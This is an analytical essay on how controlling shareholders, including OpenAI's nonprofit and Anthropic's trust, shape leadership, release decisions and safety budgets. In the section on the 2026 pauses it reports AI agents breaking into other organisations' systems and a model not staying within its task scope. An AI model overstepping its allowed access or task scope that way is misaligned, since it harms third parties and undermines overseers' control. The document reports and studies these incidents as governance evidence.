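For years the foundation did little that outsiders could see, while demand for obesity drugs made Novo Nordisk the most valuable listed company in Europe. Then Eli Lilly's rival drugs took much of the American market, and by May 2025 Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half in under a year. The company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. It also announced that Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run the company until 2016, would attend board meetings as an observer.

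Mike Doustdar, who had led Novo Nordisk's international business, took over as chief executive in August. In September he announced that the company would cut about 9,000 of its 78,400 jobs, more than half of them in Denmark. The company expected to save 8 billion Danish kroner a year (about $1.25 billion) by the end of 2026 and said it would put the money into diabetes and obesity. In October it stopped its research on cell therapy.

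The fight over the board became public only later that month. The directors had proposed adding a few people with new skills, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. When they couldn't agree, the chair, the vice chair and five other independent directors said they would not stand for re-election. In November, shareholders elected Sørensen chair. He had criticised the old board for being too slow to see how the American market was changing.

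The company announced the job cuts and ended the cell therapy research before the foundation replaced the board. The new chief executive presented the cuts as his own plan. The foundation may well have influenced them, since its chair attended board meetings from the spring onwards, but what he said there is not public.

The foundation's visible influence was over appointments. It took part in the discussions that led to a new chief executive, and then it changed the directors. The company moved money and staff soon after the chief executive changed. This fits the prediction about appointments, and also Fee and colleagues' finding that company policy changes most when a board replaces a chief executive because of a problem. The case is weaker evidence of the foundation's own effect, because ordinary shareholders who had lost half their money would probably also have demanded a new chief executive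 and lower costs.

The foundation also gave up much of its independence from the company, because the same man now chaired both boards. This should make the foundation better informed about the company but less able to judge it as an outsider would.

### The Hershey Trust in 2002

Milton Hershey, who founded the American chocolate company, left his fortune to a trust for a school for poor children. By 2002 the Hershey Trust had about 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods and a little under a third of its shares. More than half of the trust's wealth depended on this one company. Most of the trust's board thought this was too risky for the school, and in July the public learned that the trust had asked the company to look for a buyer.

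The trust wanted to sell the company and hold a safer collection of investments. It had no complaint about how the company divided its money among its chocolate products. A sale would have been a far larger intervention than any budget change, and the new owner would have decided what happened to the factories.

People in the town of Hershey, many of whom worked for the company, protested. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who supervises charities and was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale. In September a judge temporarily blocked it. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley still offered about $12.5 billion, but the trust's board voted ten to seven to call off the sale. Under pressure from the attorney general, several members who had supported the sale then left the board, and the state passed a law that made any later sale harder.

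The trust had formal authority to sell its shares and knew what they were worth, but it could not withstand outsiders who could make that authority very hard to use. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated, in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), that news of a possible sale had raised the company's share price by more than 25%, and that canceling the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The trust lost about $850 million of that, money that could have gone to the school. By these estimates, the attorney general protected the town at the children's expense. His defenders could answer that Milton Hershey had built the town as well as the school, and that a share price doesn't measure the harm a closed factory does to the people around it.

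In November 2007, the trust tried a more ordinary method and replaced most of Hershey's directors because it was disappointed with the company's profits. Hershey had already chosen David West as its next chief executive, and early in 2008 he announced that the company would raise its advertising spending by about a fifth in each of the next two years. As at Novo Nordisk, the controlling shareholder changed the company's leadership, and the new spending plan came from the chief executive.

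## What the governing documents of OpenAI and Anthropic provide

Hershey's trust chose the directors and left the spending plan to the chief executive. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have published a fair amount about their controlling bodies' powers. Most of it also concerns who sits on the board.

The main text for OpenAI is a memorandum of understanding it signed in October 2025 with the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charities in the state. OpenAI was reorganising its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, and the Attorney General agreed not to object, relying on a list of commitments from OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists many of the same commitments.

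Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, as a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. It set out the structure again in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a week later in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), whose cover page describes the governance in almost the same words. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

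| What the power reaches | OpenAI's nonprofit | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Appoints all the company's directors and can remove them (clause 2) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Single decisions | Must approve six listed kinds of change (clause 7); its Safety and Security Committee approves safety-related actions (clause 9) and can halt a release (clause 11) | Receives advance notice of certain major actions |
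| Resources | Can claim staff, technology and services for its own work, and its board settles disputes about what it needs (clause 13) | No power described |

### OpenAI's directors and the nonprofit's vetoes

The nonprofit keeps its power over appointments as long as it holds the company's Class N common stock, and only its own board can decide to give that stock up. Clause 2 gives it the "sole" power to appoint directors. In both attorneys general's lists, "sole" applies to appointing directors but not to removing them, so someone else may also be able to remove a director, though the nonprofit would still choose the replacement.

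The two boards may consist largely of the same people. Clause 14 requires only that, within a year, one nonprofit director besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee serve on the nonprofit's board alone. If all the others sit on both boards, they have a company director's knowledge of the business, but they are also supervising themselves. Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation's board kept some distance from the company, and OpenAI's rules require little such distance. The memorandum does require annual training for anyone on both boards in the duties they owe to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

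Clause 7 adds six consent rights. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend its corporate governance guidelines or its stated mission, to sell itself or its material assets, to issue more Class N stock, to create most kinds of new stock that would vote on directors, or to change its charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder. These rights protect the company's structure but, unlike those held by the founder of Moelis & Company, don't cover the annual budget or the appointment of senior officers. A contract to rent a million chips wouldn't need approval under this clause either, because the clause covers selling assets, not acquiring them.

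Under clause 8, directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, whereas directors of other public benefit corporations have to balance the company's purpose against shareholders' returns.

This rule could in principle affect a budget. Suppose the invented company's directors had worked under it and had learned of Plan B. One director could have argued that how many chips the safety researchers get is a safety issue, so the board must ignore the cost to investors. The finance chief could have replied that this reasoning would make almost any budget a safety issue. Even if the director had won, the mission might not have required Plan B. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely defend either plan under it.

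### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, has the strongest powers over individual decisions. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board. The first chair under the new structure was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

Under clause 9, a contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Under clause 11, the committee can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The theory predicted that mission control would be strongest over separate, visible decisions like these.

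The approval right may extend beyond releases, since it covers safety practices in both developing and deploying models. A loan of chips that interrupts safety testing might therefore need the committee's approval. But the right has to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the reorganisation, so a committee that had never approved chip transfers would have trouble claiming that it now could. The most severe measure the memorandum lists is halting a release. It is less clear that the committee could stop a training run, or stop the company's own researchers from using an unreleased model.

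The committee gets some of its information from the board it is meant to check. Clause 10 lets the committee's chair attend every meeting of the company's board and receive the material its directors regularly receive, plus any extra safety material they are given. In the invented company, the directors never saw weekly figures for chip use, so a chair with these rights wouldn't have seen them either. A member of a German supervisory board could have demanded a report. The committee may have wider rights under the nonprofit's September 2024 resolution, which set out its authority, but the memorandum quotes only one sentence of that resolution.

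A committee that can stop releases can also influence how a company allocates resources. Suppose the invented company expects a new model to earn $50 million a week, and a committee holds the model back until the company finishes some tests. With 2,000 chips, the tests take six weeks. Renting the chips costs about $6.5 million, while the delay costs $300 million in revenue. If 4,000 chips would finish the tests in three weeks, the total rent stays the same and the company earns $150 million more, so the chief executive has a strong financial reason to provide the extra chips quickly.

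This works for tests that a model has to pass before release. No release depends on research that might make models safer in five years, so the chief executive might well take the chips for testing from that research. A committee that often used its power to halt releases could therefore increase testing and reduce longer-term safety research without voting on either.

### The nonprofit's claim on staff and resources

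Clause 13 is the only part of the memorandum that directly gives the nonprofit a claim on the company's resources. It describes an agreement under which the company must supply, free of charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires to support its mission. Examples include advanced research, intellectual property, AI models, related tools, operational support and the company's employees. If they disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The company can't end the agreement without the nonprofit's written consent.

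Unlike the holder of a veto, the nonprofit can make its own proposal here, and it makes the final decision. It also needs much less information about the company, because the dispute is about the nonprofit's own needs, which its board should know best.

But the company has to provide these resources to the nonprofit itself. Suppose a nonprofit controlled the invented AI company on the same terms and wanted its own laboratory for testing models. It could ask for 1,000 chips, worth $28 million a year, and two dozen engineers. If the executives offered half of that, the nonprofit's board could insist on the full amount if the request was reasonable. The board couldn't use the clause to move 1,000 chips from the company's product teams to its safety researchers, because the nonprofit would receive nothing.

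The narrower reading is much more likely to be right, because the clause is about the nonprofit's "access" to staff and resources, and the Delaware Department of Justice uses the same word in its summary. If the parties had wanted to give the nonprofit a say over the company's research budget, they could easily have added the budget to the consent rights in clause 7. The argument for a broader reading is that clause 3 gives the company and the nonprofit the same mission, so anything that makes the company's models safer arguably supports the nonprofit's mission too. A determined board might therefore say that it needs a well-funded safety team inside the company.

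Even so, the clause could matter a lot, because it sets no upper limit on requests. Computing power isn't among the examples, but the list isn't meant to be complete, and a testing laboratory needs chips to run a model. The main restraint is reasonableness, a requirement that appears four times in the clause. A request for 2% of the invented company's chips would probably pass, but one for 30% would start an argument about whether any nonprofit could reasonably need so many, and might end in court. Directors who sit on both boards would also be taking the chips from a plan they had just approved in their other role.

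The executives would decide which team gave up the 1,000 chips. They could offset the nonprofit's gain by taking the chips from the company's own safety researchers, just as a museum can offset a restricted gift by spending less of its own money on the same purpose. Clause 13 does not entitle the nonprofit to a guaranteed minimum for those researchers.

### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic divides votes and profits among five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) describes each class in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

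| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, at most 49.9% of general votes together |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

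Only Classes A and N carry economic rights. The general votes cover most shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. Based on share counts that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* took from the prospectus, the seven founders own roughly a tenth of the company, far less than their share of the votes.

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it. If no majority agrees, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. If exactly three remained, two of them could direct just over half of all general votes.

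Shareholders of a Delaware company don't vote on its budget, so the Class F share gives the founders no direct say over chips or staff. They hardly need one, because Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chair of the board. They manage the people who draft the company's plans, and she chairs the meetings where the board considers them.

### What Anthropic's trust can do

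The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors, called Class T directors in the prospectus. It can't dismiss executives itself, as a company spokesperson said in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reaches the same conclusion from the prospectus. But the board chooses the chief executive, so a trust that elects most of the board could replace him indirectly, provided its directors agreed. They would have to make that decision themselves, since directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders and can't simply take orders from the trust.

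If the trust controlled the invented company, it couldn't reject Plan A itself. It could tell its directors that it was worried about safety research, and replace any who ignored this concern. The directors could then vote the budget down or ask what management had left out. The trust would be in much the same position as a Danish foundation.

Anthropic didn't design the trust to deal with budgets. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the trust to focus on extreme events, for example by ensuring that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first. The trust would do this by influencing executives' incentives, possibly including their pay. Anthropic's expectation doesn't legally limit the trust, but it affects who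 agrees to be a trustee and how trustees see their job.

The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post based on the company's charter before the listing. OpenAI's nonprofit can block a sale of material assets by withholding its approval, whereas Anthropic's trust would receive notice of a transfer and would have to persuade its directors to stop it.

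The trustees' backgrounds affect what they can do with such a notice. In October 2026, four of the five seats were filled, by a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that this looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The trustees are probably well equipped to choose directors and judge a chief executive, but they would need expert help to decide whether a safety team had enough chips.

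The trustees elect their own successors. Anthropic said when it announced Richard Fontaine's appointment that they do so in consultation with the company. This gives executives some influence over who supervises them, though apparently no veto.

### Four seats or three

Accounts differ on how many of the seven board seats the trust fills on its own. Some say four, and others say three, with the last director chosen jointly. The prospectus supports four. It describes the Class T directors as a majority of the authorised board, which means at least four of the seven, and says the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" them. The founders' share carries a vote only on the other directors. In the pre-listing charter, loops also found four seats for the trust, two for common shareholders and one for holders of preferred stock.

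The word "generally" allows for exceptions. The charter also refers to a voting agreement that the trust appears to have joined, and that agreement could restrict which directors the trust may choose. If it required joint consent for the fourth director, the trust could choose three directors freely and veto candidates for the fourth seat, but it could not choose a majority on its own.

For much of 2026 the trust had no such majority anyway. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had chosen, resigned in May, and by 7 October the trust hadn't replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. If filling the fourth seat did require joint agreement, a failure to agree would have favoured management.

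### The board's committees

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both appear to hold seats that the trust fills. The committee belongs to the company's own board, whereas OpenAI's belongs to the nonprofit. Anthropic's published summaries describe no separate right for the committee to halt a release. Its two members can still ask for reports and press the rest of the board to act, and *Marchand* gives them a legal reason to do so.

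Because Anthropic's trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust doesn't have to accept the committee's suggestions, but part-time trustees might find it convenient to start from them. OpenAI promised California that only independent directors would sit on its equivalent committee.

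### Who can change the arrangement

Only the nonprofit's board can approve the main changes to OpenAI's structure, and it must give California's Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. Members of its strategy committee must also be available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year. Delaware's Attorney General represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity. Both attorneys general could go to court if the nonprofit's directors neglected the mission, but neither has agreed to review budgets.

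Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is accountable mainly to private parties. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes John Morley, a law professor who helped design the trust, and his colleagues as saying that the company and sufficiently large groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms. These parties might not object if the trustees gave too little attention to safety because they wanted the company to grow.

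In 2023 Anthropic also disclosed a "failsafe" that allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share would rise as the trust gained seats. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders couldn't check the details, and that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

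The later charter only partly resolves this. According to loops, it contains no override, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent. Any override would therefore have to be in the trust's own agreement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. They would probably do so through Class E stock, which gives employees votes on a few matters and no other rights.

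If he is right, management and staff could together remove the trust that is supposed to check them, so it would be reluctant to appoint directors whom both groups strongly opposed. But the founders would need the employees' support, and employees who joined because of the mission might side with the trust. The trust would therefore be much better protected in a dispute that divided the company than in one where everyone inside wanted to develop AI faster.

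According to KSL, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms when the founders' special share disappears, so outsiders will need longer to replace the directors. KSL also explains that the company's public benefit provisions would still bind the directors if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the trust's share.

### Who decides on a release

Both companies have written rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, and under both, executives decide first. OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which covers models that could cause severe harm. In the April 2025 version, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The committee, which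 also has the halt power in clause 11, is best understood as a second check on a decision that management has already made.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases the safeguards a model needs on what the model can do. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a forum post of the company's 2023 announcements, presents the first version as a "current best guess" that Anthropic expected to correct. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model. They had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the trust before the release. The trust could therefore object in advance but couldn't prevent the release. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these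 rules describe the arrangement before then.

In the same versions, OpenAI made its chief executive, or his designate, responsible for resourcing the work the framework required, and Anthropic made its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for seeing that the policy had sufficient resources. Both responsibilities sat with management, and neither set of rules let the nonprofit or the trust decide what resources were sufficient.

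### Computing power, staff and safety budgets

None of these texts gives OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust a right to set or approve the computing power, headcount or money that the company devotes to safety research. The evidence is better for OpenAI, because the memorandum lists the nonprofit's approval rights and approval of a budget isn't among them. The prospectus's cover page gives only the main features of Anthropic's structure, so a narrower right could exist elsewhere. Such a right would be surprising, though, because Anthropic expected the trust to stay out of ordinary decisions.

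Other agreements could contain such a right. OpenAI must send California's Attorney General the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, but the memorandum doesn't require it to publish that contract or the agreement on staff and resources. In early October 2026, loops reported that Anthropic's trust agreement, voting agreement and investors' rights agreement weren't public, and said the share sale might make the first two public. The investors' rights agreement may be the most relevant to budgets, because such agreements sometimes give investors a say over the annual budget.

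Long-term supplier contracts may restrict a future board more than any of these documents do. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about twelve years of revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $16.8 billion, so the company needs its revenue to grow to pay them. Directors whom the trust elects next year could still give safety researchers a larger share of the chips. But the trust's right to elect directors doesn't let it cancel contracts that earlier boards accepted, so the new directors would also have to find the money for those.

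## How control has worked in practice at AI companies

The rights in OpenAI's and Anthropic's governing documents matter only if somebody uses them, and a few public episodes give some idea of how often that happens. Most involve OpenAI, where a lawsuit and two attorneys general have made a good deal of information public.

| Episode | What moved | Who decided, as far as outsiders know | Known part of the nonprofit or trust |
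|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% promise, 2023–24 | Less computing power than promised | Executives | None |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | The chief executive, for four days | The nonprofit's board | Made the decision |
| Delayed OpenAI models | Release dates | Committee and management | Two formal requests, and questions that delayed others |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | Training time and computing power | Executives | Oversight of the investigation |
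| Anthropic's pause, 2026 | Training time and about 150 engineers | Executives | None |
| Meta's delay, 2026 | A release date | Executives | Meta has no such body |

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike.

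Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to Fortune (2024), he also accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products" and said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for quite some time.

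The wording left executives a lot of discretion. Suppose the invented AI company had made the same promise when it had 50,000 chips under contract for four years. A fifth of that is 40,000 chip-years. The company could meet the promise by giving the researchers 10,000 chips every year, or by starting with 4,000 and adding another 4,000 each year. Ten months into the second schedule, nobody could prove that the company had broken the promise. The promise also covered only what the company had already secured, so the researchers' share of the total would shrink as the company added chips.

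The nonprofit's board formally controlled OpenAI throughout, but what it did about the promise is not public. Sutskever, who knew the subject well, sat on the board until November 2023 and gave it the kind of inside knowledge that Fama and Jensen wanted on boards. After he left, nobody from the team had a seat. To enforce the promise, the board could have turned it into a monthly minimum of chips.

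### What OpenAI's directors knew

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. As Stokel-Walker recounts, he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

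Several people who had worked with Altman testified in 2026 about what OpenAI's old board knew. They testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accusing the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Tasha McCauley, a former director, said the board lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed", as quoted by Courthouse News. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

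Executives could apparently be misinformed too. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said Altman had once told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, which was separate from the board of directors. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

The testimony calls for some caution because Musk's lawyers used it to support his case, Zilis works for one of his companies and has four children with him, and the jury rejected the suit, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. But McCauley's complaint is what the models of authority predict. The directors had the right to stop the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but they couldn't use it if nobody told them the release was coming.

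### The committee that delayed models

OpenAI's new board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman was one of the four directors who led it, even though it reviewed the safety decisions of the company he ran as chief executive. He left the committee in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*).

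Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, gave the best evidence so far of a mission controller using its powers. He testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quoted the testimony in a report and found it encouraging, but noted that details of when and why the committee had acted were missing.

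What Kolter described could be a two-day delay to finish paperwork or a two-month delay to fix a dangerous fault. The rate of formal requests also depends on how many models the committee reviewed. Two requests across 20 models would be a rate of 10%, four times the rate at which the Israeli boards refused all or part of a proposal, while two across 80 would match the Israeli rate.

The lack of pushback could mean that executives respected the committee, or that it asked only for delays they would have accepted anyway. The informal questions may have had more effect than the formal requests. An executive who once lost two weeks because the committee wanted a missing test result will probably assign chips and people to that test earlier next time, although there is no public data on whether this has happened.

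### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little direction, broke into another company's systems. Staff made the known decisions that preceded the breach. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that the test did not need to stop. When agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed its tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these earlier problems. A committee that mostly reviews models before release may not routinely hear about tests that are still running.

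Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. The company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Much other research also had to stop until staff could move it to more secure computers, and the company gave priority to moving safety and alignment work. That was a decision about priorities among teams, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that directors took part in it.

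The second reason OpenAI gave for slowing down was that Astra, a model still in development, might be unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company's Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also told the White House about the delay. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released Astra on 3 September.

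Both company posts attribute the decisions to "we" and mention no board or committee. Amelia Glaese and Saachi Jain, who are responsible for safety at the company, explained the safeguards to reporters, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. This suggests that executives made the decisions, as the framework provides. But companies often leave directors out of announcements, so the committee may have approved the pause or pressed for it. The only role OpenAI has publicly described for the committee was to oversee the investigation of the break-in.

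The incident also led OpenAI to require automatic monitoring of many more training runs and tests. It estimated that this took roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored, whereas the 20% it promised in 2023 was a share of all the computing power it had secured. If the invented company used 15,000 of its 50,000 chips for work that needed monitoring, the monitoring would take another 3,000, or 6% of the total. That is more than half of what its safety researchers have, and executives would have to take those chips from other work. OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra wherever the model works with tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

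The April 2025 version of the framework set out no safeguards for models at the highest level of risk, because OpenAI intended to update it before any model got there. Astra reached that level in cybersecurity before the update. The Not For Private Gain coalition concluded that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards instead of applying standards written in advance. A supervising committee would also find it much harder to check executives against a standard they are still drafting.

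Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which ["didn't quite meet the bar"], according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks and that the company's head of safety systems gave the reasons for holding it back. So executives also hold models back themselves. They may do so because they expect the committee to object, or they might do the same without one.

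Anthropic also paused some training that summer, after its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, the largest transfer of staff in any of these episodes. The trust had no power to order the transfer and, with one of its board seats empty, lacked a majority of directors to push it through. Any advice the trustees gave is not public.

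Paying customers also want security, reliability and privacy. A software company with no mission beyond profit might well move 150 engineers after a security failure, so the transfer is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would do the same for research that earns nothing.

### Companies without a mission controller

Meta is a useful comparison because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes, and no nonprofit or trust chooses its directors. Meta's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and in September 2026 Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Three companies with very different owners had similar accidents and responded in broadly similar ways. Fear of lawsuits, regulators and lost customers could explain all three responses.

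An older comparison gives less support to the idea that mission control makes a company more cautious. Google already had its own chatbot technology when OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled, went first by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's executives told staff that they were moving more cautiously than a small start-up because Google had more reputation to lose. But Google also had a very profitable search business to protect, so its caution may have had little to do with safety.

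No one at Meta could overrule Zuckerberg if he changed his mind, whereas OpenAI's committee can hold back a model that the executives want to release. This difference can be observed only when the committee and the executives disagree, and Kolter's two formal requests are the only known occasions when they might have.

### Who does the overseeing

Even a committee with strong powers needs people to read test results and question engineers. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but it had not yet appointed a chief executive, and the committee's members were part-time directors.

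The nonprofit can easily afford such staff. It granted $7.6 million in 2024 and in March 2026 pledged $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). One per cent of that pledge would pay twenty experts $500,000 each. The company must also lend it staff on reasonable request, although borrowed engineers would be reviewing their own colleagues' work. If the nonprofit has nobody doing this job, the most likely reasons are that hiring has been slow or that the job is a low priority.

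Another worry is that the two boards have nearly the same members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The nonprofit also has its own financial interest. It owned 26% of the company at the restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and will receive more shares if the shares' value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could lead the nonprofit to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The directors wouldn't receive that money themselves, so it should tempt them less than shares of their own would.

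According to the same statement, shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it.

Personal interests can enter decisions about how a company allocates resources. About two months after its restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract for computing power with the chip maker Cerebras. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, which cites material from Musk's lawsuit, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. The contract may still have been a good one if OpenAI badly needed the chips. But the nonprofit has no consent right over such purchases, so any check on the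 contract had to come from the company's own board.

### Paul Christiano and outside assessors

On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also advises the American government on AI, and in that job he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

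Christiano's appointment met the restructuring agreement's requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum, made about six weeks before the deadline. That seems too harsh, because the choice of person matters more than the date. Christiano is much better placed than most directors to judge whether a safety team's experiments justify the chips they use. But he is only one part-time member of a committee that can judge only what it is shown.

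In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside research groups, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These assessors could do for safety roughly what an outside auditor does for the accounts if they report directly to the committee, but the committee gains much less if their findings reach the directors only through management.

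OpenAI's first annual report on progress towards its mission was due around the end of October 2026, but the company seems not to have published it by 19 November. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to explain in the report when the committee has delayed models, and to give specific numbers for the money, staff and technology the committee receives. OpenAI may disclose much less, because the board of a public benefit corporation decides what to report about the company's benefits and harms, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability explains in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

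### How much goes to safety

There are almost no reliable figures on the share of staff or computing power that goes to safety. The 20% promised in 2023 was a target, and the 20% for monitoring in 2026 is a share of only part of the company's computing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that departures had cut the number of people working on the safety of very advanced AI from about 30 to about 16. His count left out people who worked on security or on preventing misuse of current products. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023, so 30 people would have been about 4% of its staff.

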